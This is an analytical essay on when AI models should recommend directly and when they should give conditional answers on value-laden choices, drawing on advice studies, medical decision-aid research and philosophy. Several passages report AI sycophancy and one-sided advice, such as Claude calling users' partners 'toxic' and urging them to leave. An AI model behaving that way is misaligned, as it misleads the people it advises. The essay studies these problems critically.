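At 90%, an if-then answer is better than "take job B" only if fewer than about 8% of users pick the wrong branch. One sentence about dinner can therefore make the direct recommendation better.

Developers can also give an assistant information about the user in advance, though the benefits so far look modest. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, usually about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, people whose model had been given personal details about them reported higher well-being than people whose model had not. In a longer study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice on five consecutive days. How useful and competent they found the model depended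 more on repeated use than on whether it had information about them. Neither result shows whether the models had understood anyone's values.

Guesses about values can also be stereotypes. An assistant that knows only that the user is a mother of two might assume she wants shorter hours when she actually wants the promotion. The assistant can limit the damage by giving its reason: "Since you miss having dinner with your children, take job B." *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes agreeing with an adviser's decision from agreeing with its reasoning, and a user who hears the reason can check both.

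A direct recommendation does not always replace the user's values with the assistant's. An assistant that says "take job B" because 70% of people in this position would prefer it is guessing at the user's values, not expressing its own. The user also still makes the decision, and can disagree and take job A.

People often follow an assistant's advice. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of those who discussed a personal problem later said they had followed the advice, and the figure stayed above 60% when the stakes were high. But 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted about their hobbies also said they had followed the model's advice, so a good part of the total may reflect advice that was easy to follow or participants overstating how far they followed it. People also follow advice because they have thought it over and agree with it.

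Sharma and colleagues used a model to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025 for signs that users might come to believe falsehoods, or hand over their moral judgements or decisions that depend on their values. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of at least one of these. Across all subjects, severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed case of a user adopting a value judgement that was not their own, but they could only have found one if the user had said so in the same conversation.

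They judge deference by whether the person ends up acting against their own values, and don't regard it as harmful in itself. Users also gave the flagged conversations more approval than average, which may mean they like flattery or really want someone else to decide.

A user who asks "which job should I take?" has asked for a view, and refusing to give one can be paternalistic too, because it shields the user from an opinion on the theory that they can't weigh it for themselves. Doctors debated this in the 1990s. In *Physician recommendations and patient autonomy* (1996), Timothy Quill and Howard Brody criticised an "independent choice" model in which doctors gave patients the options and the odds but withheld their own recommendations. They argued that this model confuses autonomy with independence and sacrifices competence for control. At least one test of AI assistants, *HumanAgencyBench*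 (2025), leans the other way. It deducts eight points when an assistant makes an important decision for the user or pushes hard for one choice, and two when the assistant doesn't say that the decision is up to the user. Both deductions apply whether or not the user asked for a recommendation.

Despite these objections, it is still fair to make the narrower complaint that a bare "take job B" doesn't state what it assumes about the user's values. An if-then answer states that assumption, but so does a recommendation with a reason or a stated exception, which also gives the user the view they asked for. Respect for autonomy is therefore a reason to avoid the bare verdict when the choice depends on the user's values, but not a reason to prefer an if-then answer that gives both options equal weight over "take job B, unless an extra free hour is worth less than $26 to you".

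### When one model advises very many people

The autonomy argument concerns one conversation at a time. Suppose a million people have the same two offers, and that 700,000 of them value a free hour at $40 and 300,000 at $15. If an assistant tells them all to take job B and they all do, the 300,000 end up in the wrong job. The expected-utility calculation already counts those losses, so scale is a separate argument only if giving everyone the same advice causes some further harm.

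It could do so in at least two ways. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people find out how to live partly by seeing others live differently, and nobody could learn from seeing others in job A if nobody took it. The million choices would also affect one another. With so many applicants for jobs with short hours, employers could cut the pay, and job B might stop being the better choice for many of the people who took it. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites theoretical work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showing that relying on the same algorithmic advice can help each individual and still leave society worse off.

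The danger is greater if different companies' models also lean the same way. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. They posed each question against 625 background situations and scored the answers on ten values, including power, security and tradition. They scored about 95,000 human respondents on the same scales. People varied widely, while the leading models sat close together at the edge of the human range or beyond it. For most models, the gap to the most similar country was larger than the gap between the two most different countries.

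The human respondents fell into five broad types. The rarest, about 10.5% of people, score high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Nine of the 12 leading closed models that Zhang and colleagues list came closest to this type, but six of those nine are OpenAI models, which probably resemble one another anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Doubao 1.5 came closest to a more conventional type. The models' answers also shifted with the background situation, and most of the prompts were in English. Agreeing with a survey statement also differs considerably from telling a person which job to take.

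*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to advice because it compares the actions people and models prefer in particular situations. Where human judges split about evenly, models agreed with themselves more than 91% of the time on average, and with one another more than 83% of the time. A single person asked 20 times would probably be consistent too. The agreement between models is more troubling, because users who switched assistants would mostly hear the same thing.

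It is less clear whether this makes people more alike. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed dilemmas with a model and wrote their own advice about them. Participants borrowed language from their own conversations in their advice, but the researchers detected no convergence between participants. The conversations did temporarily shift people's priorities towards personal concerns. Models may therefore push many people in one direction without making them all give the same advice.

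If-then answers should reduce the effect where verdicts cause it. Suppose the million job-seekers get the $26 threshold and 20% of them pick the wrong branch. Then 620,000 take job B and 380,000 take job A, and the number in the wrong job falls from 300,000 to 200,000. More than a third of the people in job A are there by mistake, so not all of the extra variety is a gain. If-then answers would not correct for a shift in users' priorities during the conversation, because users would choose a branch after the shift. The same model would also still choose the options and conditions for everyone.

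An assistant could instead tailor its direct recommendations to each user. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had GPT-4o choose between Facebook pages on behalf of 1,000 users. Without any information about the user, it favoured popular pages. With a profile of the user, this bias fell by more than half, but the pages it chose for each user covered a narrower range of topics. Something similar could happen with career advice, though choosing a job is not much like following a Facebook page. An assistant that remembers someone as ambitious may keep steering them towards jobs with long hours after they have children, whereas an if-then answer lets them choose afresh each time.

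### When the value is not the user's to set

A condition about the user's values implies that either answer is acceptable. That is fine for "if an extra free hour is worth more than $26 to you", because the hour may reasonably be worth less. But "if money matters more to you than honesty, don't tell the buyer about the fault" can be true whatever the user wants, and it still presents deceiving the buyer as a reasonable option. Immanuel Kant called instructions that depend on what someone wants hypothetical imperatives. He thought moral ones were categorical, meaning that they apply whatever you want. An if-then answer with value conditions makes every instruction hypothetical, which is a problem if the choice could harm someone else, if the user is in danger, or if one of the options may be wrong.

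### A controlling partner

A woman writes that her husband monitors her phone, criticises her friendships and times her trips to the grocery store. "If you value the relationship more than your independence, stay; if not, leave" would be a terrible answer, because it treats his surveillance as something she should expect to accept in a marriage. He may also have partly shaped her preferences, since someone whose husband keeps telling her she is unreasonable may well say she values keeping the peace.

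In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) took this post from a relationship advice forum on Reddit. The top reply told the woman that she didn't need her husband's permission to live her life and should start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

The study gave 11,565 posts from the forum to four models, chosen partly for their low cost, and compared their replies with the highest-voted substantial comment on each post. Its "leave ratio" is the number of words such as "leave", "divorce" and "run", divided by the total number of those words and words such as "stay", "communicate" and "forgive". Van Nuenen separately examined 153 posts where at least 70% of the substantial comments used the language of leaving.

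| Who replied | Leave ratio, all 11,565 posts | Leave ratio, 153 posts with strong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Top community comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

These ratios come from counting words on a published list, so they don't measure the share of replies that recommended leaving. A model that tells someone to "stay safe" or "stay with a friend" adds to the count for staying. In a hand check of 50 pairs of replies, the human reply was more in favour of leaving than the model's in 76% of pairs, so the difference is probably real, even if its size is uncertain.

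Van Nuenen argues that there is a limit to how directive the models will be, however clear the situation, because the gap is widest where the forum is most certain. The table only partly supports this. On the 153 posts, the community's ratio is 50% higher and the models' ratios are 40% to 70% higher. The gap also widens partly because the study picked those posts for their comments about leaving. The 891 posts that all four models classified as involving harm are better evidence. On those posts, the models' ratio was 0.39 and the community's was 0.64, so a failure to notice the harm can't explain the difference.

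More advanced models have a related tendency to reassure people. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compared GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro with human replies to 1,280 situations from Reddit. A grading model classed 91.3–99.8% of the models' replies as mainly reassuring, compared with 46.2% of the human ones. A reassuring reply can still tell someone to leave, so this doesn't show whether the more advanced models have the same reluctance.

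Van Nuenen stresses that the forum is an imperfect standard. Voters reward blunt, confident answers. Commenters hear one side of the story, can't follow up to see whether their advice helped, and tend to assume that the poster has money and somewhere to go. They are also most certain about familiar kinds of story, which may not be the most serious. Controlling behaviour accounts for 28% of the posts with strong agreement but only 8% of all posts. Models can make the forum's mistakes too. Sharma and colleagues found long conversations in which Claude heard only one side, called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and told the users to leave.

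A good answer to the woman would be direct about some things and conditional about others. The assistant can tell her that what she describes is controlling behaviour, that she is entitled to see her friends, and that she should talk to a domestic violence service, using a device her husband can't check. NYU's *AI advice in the real world*, a web page about high-stakes advice, calls for answers that fit the user's actual situation and lead to safe, feasible actions. Neither "leave" nor "talk to him" meets that standard without more information, because violence often gets worse around the time someone leaves. Whether and when to leave is still up to her, but the assistant can give advice that depends on facts such as whether he has threatened her, whether he has a weapon, and whether she has money of her own. For example, it could say, "If he has ever threatened you, don't tell him you are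 leaving until you have a safety plan."

### Hiding a defect from a buyer

Suppose someone is selling a used car with a gearbox that is about to fail and would cost $4,000 to repair, and asks an assistant whether to mention it. By keeping quiet, the seller could gain up to that amount at the expense of a buyer who never agreed to take the risk. The seller's values can't settle the question because the buyer would pay, so the assistant should directly recommend telling the buyer.

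The argument for leaving more to the seller is old. In *On Duties* (44 BC), Cicero recounts a dispute between two Stoic philosophers about a man selling an unhealthy, badly built house. Diogenes of Babylon thought that the seller had to disclose only what the law required, and that nobody was forcing the buyer to buy. Antipater of Tarsus compared keeping quiet to refusing to show a lost traveller the way. Cicero sided with Antipater. Diogenes has a point about small matters. Reasonable people disagree about whether a seller must mention a noisy neighbour, so an assistant could leave that choice to the seller. They are much less likely to disagree about whether a seller must mention a gearbox that may fail on a motorway.

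An if-then answer is still useful here, as long as every branch is honest: "Tell the buyer. If you need to sell quickly, take $4,000 off the price. If you can wait, repair the gearbox first."

### Eating meat

Whether it is wrong to eat meat is a harder case, because people who have thought carefully about it still disagree. Many would say that an assistant should therefore leave the question open. It has no special authority on ethics, and one widely used model's verdict would reach a large share of meat eaters, who might give it more weight than it deserves. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* cites a study in which people rated language models' answers to moral problems as more trustworthy than those of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the ethics columnist of the *New York Times*. Philippa Foot offered a philosophical basis for this restraint in 1972, when she argued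 that moral demands may give reasons only to people who care about the ends they serve, though she later gave up this view. If her earlier view was right, an adviser can say little more than "if you care about animals, eat less meat."

Critics reply that this treats a moral claim as a matter of taste. "If you care about animals, eat less meat; if you don't, carry on" makes concern for animals sound like a food preference. Someone who thinks factory farming is wrong doesn't think it is wrong only for people who mind it, and the animals suffer just as much if the user doesn't care. Disagreement doesn't show that a question is a matter of taste either. In 1790 an adviser could have told British households to give up slave-grown sugar if they cared about the slaves, and could have pointed to plenty of educated people who did not. But an assistant that had learned from the opinions of 1790 might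 well have given everyone a direct recommendation to buy the sugar.

Different wording can meet part of the objection. "If it is wrong to make animals suffer for food that people could do without, stop buying factory-farmed meat" is also a conditional, but its condition is a moral claim, which the user can't make true or false by caring more or less. The assistant can give the main arguments for and against that claim, along with the facts about how farms treat animals. Different moral views may also agree on part of the answer. Someone who thinks animals matter a great deal and someone who thinks they matter a little can both conclude that meat from the cruellest farms is the first thing to give up.

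This wording makes the answer harder to use. People can estimate what a free hour is worth to them by thinking about overtime, but they can't look up whether a moral claim is true. A user who wanted the assistant's opinion also still hasn't heard it. If the user asks for it directly and the company's rules allow it, the assistant could give its opinion and add that careful people disagree. But because the assistant has so many users, even a qualified opinion could change what a lot of people eat.

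## Whether people can use answers that depend on their own values

In the two-job example, an if-then answer does worse than "take job B" once more than about a quarter of users pick the wrong branch. To pick the right one, users must understand the conditions, know which one is true of them, and act on it. A user may understand "if an extra free hour is worth more than about $26 to you" but not know whether that is true of them. Another may know that their free evenings are worth far more than that, but take job A anyway because their father thinks they should.

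No published experiment appears to have given some people an if-then answer and others a direct recommendation, then checked which group made choices that suited them better. The closest evidence comes from decades of medical research testing ways to help patients choose, and from a few recent studies of AI advice.

### Understanding the conditions

The word "if" is probably not the main obstacle. Psychologists who study reasoning have found that nearly everyone can get from "if it's raining, take the bus" and "it's raining" to "take the bus". But people tend to read too much into a conditional. Someone who hears "if you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" usually concludes that they will get nothing if they don't mow it. The linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky described this habit in 1971. A user who reads only "if you need the money, take job A" may likewise infer that job B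 is right for everyone else. An answer with two branches makes this mistake less likely because it also covers people who don't need the money.

The facts behind the branches are harder to understand, but there is strong medical evidence that patient decision aids help. These are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options, give the evidence on their benefits and harms, and help patients work out what matters to them. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests than people who received usual care (107 trials). They were also nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks (25 trials). The reviewers had high certainty in both results.

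"Usual care" here meant general information, a guideline summary or nothing at all, which made it a weak comparison. The aids' benefit also comes from explaining the options at some length, so an assistant that gives only two short if-then branches will not produce it. But the explanation need not take long, since aids that patients used during an appointment lengthened it by only a minute and a half on average, and a user can ask an assistant for more at any time.

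### Knowing which condition is true

The Cochrane reviewers also found that, in 21 trials with 9,377 participants, people who used a decision aid were 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. They rated this evidence as moderate, a step below the evidence on knowledge. In 55 trials, the aids lowered people's scores for feeling unclear about their own values by about 8 points on a 100-point scale.

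These results are encouraging, but they don't give the error rate needed for the calculation. If 40% of patients make a matching choice under usual care, a 75% improvement raises that to 70%, leaving a 30% mismatch rate, which is above break-even. If 50% match under usual care, about 88% match with an aid, and the if-then answer is clearly better. The measure also requires the choice to be informed, so someone who picked the right option without knowing the facts may count as a failure. Only about a tenth of the trials contributed to this result.

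Some decision aids also include an exercise to help patients work out what they value. Patients may rank the outcomes, divide points among them, or say how many years of healthy life they would give up to avoid living with a certain condition. In one method, they read about several characters who faced the same decision and pick the one they identify with. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 articles on trials of 43 such methods. The exercises cut the share of choices that went against the patient's values by 4 percentage points, compared with no exercise or with material that only encouraged people to think about what mattered. They also reduced decisional conflict (feeling torn or unsure) by a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect.

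The earlier calculation assumed that a clarifying question would halve the share of users in the wrong branch, from 20% to 10%. If it cut the share by only four points, to 16%, the average gain would be

9,380 − 12,560 × 0.16 ≈ $7,370

This is still better than the $6,868 from two equal branches, but well below the $8,108 from "take job B, unless an extra free hour is worth less than $26 to you". An assistant can ask better follow-up questions than a worksheet, so the benefit of asking may be larger, though a halving of errors is not assured.

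Among the types of exercise, Witteman and colleagues found that choices matched values most often with multicriteria decision analysis, in which the patient rates how much each outcome matters and a program calculates which option fits best. The program works like an if-then answer with many branches, except that it selects the branch for the patient. This supports having the assistant ask about values and do the matching itself. But part of the advantage may come from how matches are scored. If researchers compare the patient's choice with the same ratings the program used to make its suggestion, a patient who follows the suggestion is more likely to be scored as a match.

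How clear users feel may be a poor guide to whether they have picked the branch of an if-then answer that fits their values. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) tested an exercise in which people rate packages of outcomes and the software adjusts each package to their earlier answers. The exercise brought people's choices closer to their values, but they felt no clearer about those values and no less conflicted. An assistant therefore can't assume that a user who still feels torn has chosen badly, or that an answer worked because the user says they now know what they want.

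### Choosing among an assistant's suggestions

The best evidence on how people sort through an AI's suggestions is less hopeful. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios drawn from a set of ten invented ones. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or waiting to see a doctor. Some could talk to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any source they liked.

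When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, both no better than the control group.

Some of the loss happened because the model never mentioned the right condition. A Nature Asia (2026) press release on the trial describes 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes replied with misleading information. But much of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. GPT-4o mentioned at least one in 65.7% of its conversations. Since fewer than 34.5% of participants ended with a relevant answer, at least 47% of those who had seen a relevant condition failed to use it. Models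 often raised several possibilities, and people did not reliably choose the right one.

This result is discouraging for if-then answers, because they also ask the user to pick from a list. But it does not transfer directly, because the participants were sorting medical facts, which lay people have little means of checking, and were acting out somebody else's symptoms. Most people should find it easier to say whether they would give up their evenings for $25,000 a year. The models Bean and colleagues tested are also much less capable than those of late 2026, which may be better at asking for missing details. Even a better model can't make the final choice for the user, though, and that choice is harder when a list doesn't show which possibility is most likely. The trial is a reason for an assistant to state a default when it has good grounds for one.

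### How strongly a recommendation pulls

A default also has a drawback, because people follow recommendations even when they shouldn't. In *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002) gave 102 volunteers invented scenarios in which one treatment was obviously better for their health. The doctor recommended that treatment, recommended against it, or made no recommendation. The recommendations significantly changed people's choices, and recommendations against the better treatment led people away from the treatment they preferred when the doctor made no recommendation.

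In those scenarios one option was clearly better. Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, studied a choice that depends on preference. They asked 201 people, nearly all students, to imagine having torn a knee ligament, an injury for which surgery and physiotherapy usually work about equally well. Participants stated a preference, then watched a video in which a doctor told them to decide by their own preferences but also recommended one of the treatments. On a scale from 1 (surgery) to 7 (physiotherapy), preferences afterwards averaged 3.5 among those whose doctor recommended surgery and 5.6 among those whose doctor recommended physiotherapy. The two groups had not differed beforehand. About 30% of participants named the recommendation as the main reason for their choice.

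Following the doctor can be reasonable because, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, patients may assume that the doctor is relying on information they haven't heard. But participants also came to think better of whichever treatment the doctor had recommended. If they had then read an if-then answer, some would sincerely have picked the branch that favored that treatment because the doctor had just persuaded them.

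Real patients seem to respond similarly. *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions* (Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2017) followed 257 men with early prostate cancer who could have treatment or choose active surveillance, which means regular checks instead. The urologist's recommendation influenced the decision more than the patient's preference did. Peter Ubel, who worked on both this study and the one by Gurmankin and colleagues, gave figures in a talk covered by the medical news site MDedge. Of 118 men who wanted only surveillance before their appointment, 54% got it. Of 119 men with no preference, 46% had treatment, which leaves the same 54% for surveillance, so wanting surveillance apparently made no difference.

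People may follow a recommendation even when it conflicts with their own preferences, which weakens the case for "take job B, unless an extra free hour is worth less than $26 to you". The earlier calculation assumed that everyone who knows what an hour is worth to them will apply the exception correctly. Meinhardt's students had heard that they should follow their own preferences and still moved towards the doctor's, so some users who know that they value an hour at $15 will probably take job B anyway. If a quarter of them do, the average gain falls from $8,108 to about $7,630. The average gain is $6,868 for an answer with two equal branches, so the stated exception is still better unless more than about 65% of these users ignore it.

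### Who wants a recommendation

Many people want a recommendation even on decisions where values matter most. White, Evans and colleagues (2009), in *Are physicians' recommendations to limit life support beneficial or burdensome?*, interviewed 169 people who were making decisions for critically ill patients, most of them presumably relatives. Each watched two videos of a doctor and a family member discussing whether to limit life support. The videos differed only in whether the doctor gave a recommendation. Of the participants, 56% preferred the version with a recommendation, 42% preferred the version without one, and 2% found both acceptable. White and colleagues concluded that doctors should ask families whether they want a recommendation.

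People can want advice and still want control over the decision. In *An empirical study of surrogates' preferred level of control*, Johnson, Bautista and colleagues (2010) asked 230 surrogates how much control they wanted over decisions about life support. Of these, 55% wanted the final say themselves, 40% wanted to share the decision with the doctor, and 5% wanted the doctor to make it. They were far more willing to leave a technical matter, such as the choice of antibiotic, to the doctor.

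Neither study offered families an if-then answer, such as "if he would have accepted living in a nursing home, continue treatment; if not, move to comfort care". Some of the 42% who disliked the recommendation might have welcomed such an answer. The families were also trying to work out what someone else would have wanted, with a life at stake, so the percentages may not apply to someone choosing a job.

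People also want more from an adviser than agreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read three AI advisers' replies to each of eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values seemed to favour and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option but appealed to a competing value. The third used the person's own values to argue for the opposite option. Participants said which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

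| Adviser | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Opposite option, person's own values | 40% |
| Favoured option, person's own values | 31% |
| Favoured option, competing value | 29% |

The researchers suggest that people may seek advice partly to consider alternatives, as long as the alternative appeals to something they care about. If so, an if-then answer has an advantage over a direct recommendation because it covers each option. But the researchers inferred the "favoured" option from a 21-item questionnaire and never asked participants what they would do, so some people may have liked the third adviser because it recommended what they already wanted.

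The preference also disappeared when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as handling a conflict with someone close. They could reject all three for these tasks, and did so 12% of the time when they only wanted advice and 38% of the time when the adviser would act for them. People with stronger values were more likely to reject all three even when they only wanted advice. These choices between advisers were all hypothetical, so they don't show whose advice people would have followed or whether it would have served them well.

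The replies show a problem with value conditions. In one of the researchers' examples, a parent must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. An adviser can cite the family as a reason to stay home, because being present is a way of caring for them, or just as well as a reason to take the promotion, because the money will care for them in the long run. "If family matters most to you, take job B" is therefore a bad branch, even for someone who is certain that family matters most. The condition has to specify whether the family needs the parent's time or the income more, and a threshold in dollars per hour is at least an attempt to do this.

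### When the answer depends on the question

If-then answers that depend on a user's values assume that the user already has a preference. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began to cast doubt on that assumption in 1971 with gambling experiments. In a later version at a Las Vegas casino, one bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The other gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Both bets win 9 chips on average. Many people chose the first bet when they had to pick one, but put a higher price on the second when asked what each was worth.

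People sometimes choose one bet but set a higher price on another, which a person with a settled preference would not do. The usual explanation is that choosing makes people think about how likely they are to win, while setting a price makes them think about how much they could win. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often build a preference when asked for one, and that different questions lead them to different preferences.

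To use the $26 threshold, users have to put a price on an hour of their free time, which may make them think more about money than they would if they pictured an ordinary Tuesday in each job. Their price may also depend on whether they are buying or selling the hour. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) found that people who owned a mug wanted about $7 to sell it, while people without one would pay only about $3. Similarly, a user might refuse to pay a cleaner more than $12 to free up an hour, yet turn down overtime at $45. The first figure favors job A and the second favors job B, and neither is obviously what an hour is worth to them.

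An assistant can check for this by asking both questions. If both answers are above the threshold, it can recommend job B with some confidence, and if both are below, job A. If one is above and the other below, the threshold can't settle the choice for this user, and the assistant should tell them so instead of relying on the answer to whichever question it asked first. This takes one more question and catches a mistake that careful arithmetic would miss.

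Constructed preferences also make the medical evidence harder to interpret. Suppose a patient has no firm view about side effects until they have to rate their importance out of ten on a worksheet. They write down an eight, then choose the treatment with fewer side effects. The choice matches the rating, so it counts as a success in the trial. But the patient may have formed the view behind both that same afternoon, and might have written a five the day before. A better test would be whether the choice still seems right to them a year later. In the 22 trials where the Cochrane reviewers could measure regret, people who used decision aids regretted their choices about as much as people who did not. But regret also depends on how the treatment turned out, so it is a crude measure of whether the choice suited the person.

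People do have some stable preferences. Someone who has missed their daughter's bedtime every night for a year will probably give much the same answer about how much that time matters to them, however the assistant phrases the question. Phrasing affects answers most when the trade-offs are unfamiliar, and those are also the ones people are most likely to ask about.

### Choices where neither option is better

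Some people have thought hard about both options, understand their own values well and still can't choose. In the philosophy paper *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) asks what AI can contribute in such cases. Villiger starts with easy choices, where the person could in principle rank the options, even if doing so takes work. AI can help with these choices by finding options faster, estimating probabilities better and asking questions that help people see what they want. A threshold suits these choices because there is an answer for the user to find.

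The philosopher Ruth Chang uses "hard choice" differently. Villiger's example is a person deciding whether to become a doctor or a philosopher. One career offers the chance to help people, the other the pursuit of truth, and neither seems better overall. They don't seem exactly equal either, because a slightly higher salary for doctors wouldn't settle the matter for most people in this position. Chang says such options are "on a par", which she considers a fourth way two things can compare, besides better, worse and equal. Other philosophers think that the person is missing some information, that "better" is a vague word, or that the two values can't be compared at all.

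On any of these views, a precise threshold can mislead. For some users there may be no single figure at which job B becomes better than job A, only a range, say from $20 to $35 an hour, in which neither job is better. If a user inside that range asks themselves whether an hour is worth more than $26, the question may have no answer. "If an hour is clearly worth more than $35 to you, take job B; if clearly less than $20, take job A" would be more accurate, but it doesn't help the people in the middle, who probably need the most help.

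Chang thinks those people can either drift or commit. Drifters just take one of the options. People who commit choose to treat something about an option as a reason to take it, such as being the kind of person who looks after others, and so give themselves a reason they didn't have before. Villiger argues that an AI can do no more for a drifter than a coin toss would, but that it can help someone commit. Talking the choice over may lead them to a reason of their own, or they may adopt one from the AI's reply.

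One objection is that the AI is then really making the decision. Villiger agrees that it would be wrong simply to follow ChatGPT's recommendations, but holds that a reason becomes the user's own once they have recognised and endorsed it. That test seems too weak. The students in the knee experiment came to think better of whichever treatment the doctor recommended, and many would presumably have endorsed the doctor's reasons too. If the same person would have endorsed the opposite reason from a different adviser, their endorsement is little evidence that the reason is their own. It would be better evidence if they had first read a good case for each option.

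An if-then answer can supply that if its conditions describe something the user can decide. For example, the assistant could say, "If you want to be someone who is home for dinner, take job B and plan for a smaller income. If you want to find out how far you can go in this career, take job A and accept that you'll miss some dinners." Users in the middle range make one of these conditions true by choosing it, rather than by discovering that it already was, and the assistant should tell them that either would be a good choice. A direct recommendation would imply that one job is better for them, but on Chang's view neither is.

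An assistant that remembers its users could later mistake a commitment for a preference. Villiger points out that someone who commits to tennis when tennis and soccer are on a par will keep choosing tennis, just as someone who had always preferred it would. The user who committed to job B might have been just as happy with a long-hours job, and may want to reconsider when the next offer comes. Villiger suggests programming AI to flag possible cases of parity, for example when the values at stake differ in kind and neither clearly outweighs the other. This is only a sketch, and the description also fits many choices people make easily, such as whether to spend a Saturday at a museum or on a hike.

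### Choices that change what a person values

L. A. Paul described a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Her best-known example is having a first child. She argues that people who have never been parents can't know what it will be like for them, so they can't judge how good it would be. Parenthood may also change what they care about. Someone who loves going out may come to prefer staying in with the baby.

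On Paul's view, nobody without children can tell whether they would enjoy raising a child more than the freedom they would lose, so they can't apply the advice "If you would, have one." A direct recommendation is no better, since the assistant would have to guess the same thing.

People might use AI to try to predict what the person can't. Villiger discusses a proposal by Brian Earp and colleagues for software that would predict which treatment an unconscious patient would want, using the patient's own emails and social media posts as well as data about other people. For parenthood, such a program might count how many baby videos someone watches. Villiger replies that this only sorts people into finer groups. The program can't predict anything from the videos without data on how much other people who watched them enjoyed being parents, so the prediction rests on other people's experience.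 Even a perfect forecast would leave open how to weigh the person's present values against the values they would have afterwards. Villiger concludes that AI can't make a transformative choice rational if it wasn't already.

That conclusion depends on a demanding standard for rational choice. If nine out of ten people much like the user were glad they had children, that is a good reason to think the user would be glad too, even if it doesn't tell them what being a parent would feel like. Patients rely on this kind of evidence whenever they agree to an operation they have never had. Villiger's point about present and future values is stronger, because data about other parents can't settle how much weight a person should give their future self.

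Paul suggests that people ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like, including how it would change them. A person can know beforehand whether they want this, so the question suits an if-then answer rather well. An assistant could write, "If you want to find out who you would become as a parent, without knowing whether you'd like it, that is a good reason to have a child. If you are drawn to a definite picture of family life, I'd suggest talking to some parents first, because yours may not turn out that way." The second branch recommends a next step instead of a final choice, which is reasonable when the decision can wait. Villiger doubts that chatting with a simulation of one's future self would help more than talking to a real parent who used to be like the person deciding.

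Two years of 60-hour weeks can change a person as well. Someone who takes job A may get used to the money, or find that they love the work and hardly miss their evenings. They may also come to value free time much more than they do now. But taking a job is easier to reverse than becoming a parent. If the company offering job B would probably still hire the user next year because it is always short of staff, the assistant could suggest trying job A first and setting a date to reconsider. If instead job A would still be available, the user could start with job B.

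## Why if-then answers can seem evasive

A user who asks which job to take and is told that it depends may feel that the assistant avoided the question, even if they understand the if-then answer and know which branch applies to them. The complaint is fair if the assistant had an answer and withheld it, but sometimes the assistant only appeared to do so.

Someone evades a question when they appear to answer it but withhold an answer they could give. A politician who says "I won't discuss that" isn't evading the question, because nobody mistakes the reply for an answer. Someone who doesn't know the answer isn't evading it either, because they have nothing to withhold. Users can misjudge whether an answer is evasive. They may distrust an honest if-then answer or be satisfied with an evasive list of pros and cons.

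*When and Why "Staying out of It" Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) lists three tactics that psychologists have studied: answering a related question that nobody asked (dodging), making true but misleading statements (paltering), and replying with more questions (deflecting). A balanced survey can be a dodge, as when a user asks which job to take and the assistant lists the merits of each. A clarifying question can be a deflection if the assistant already knows enough to answer. But both also have honest uses, so neither is proof of evasion by itself.

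### What "it depends" implies

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people infer more than a speaker says. Listeners expect a speaker to give as much information as is needed, to say only what they have evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear. Grice called these expectations maxims. When a reply seems to break one, the listener looks for an explanation, and Grice called what they infer a conversational implicature. In one of his examples, someone planning a trip to France asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France." Because the answer is too vague to be useful, the listener concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town.

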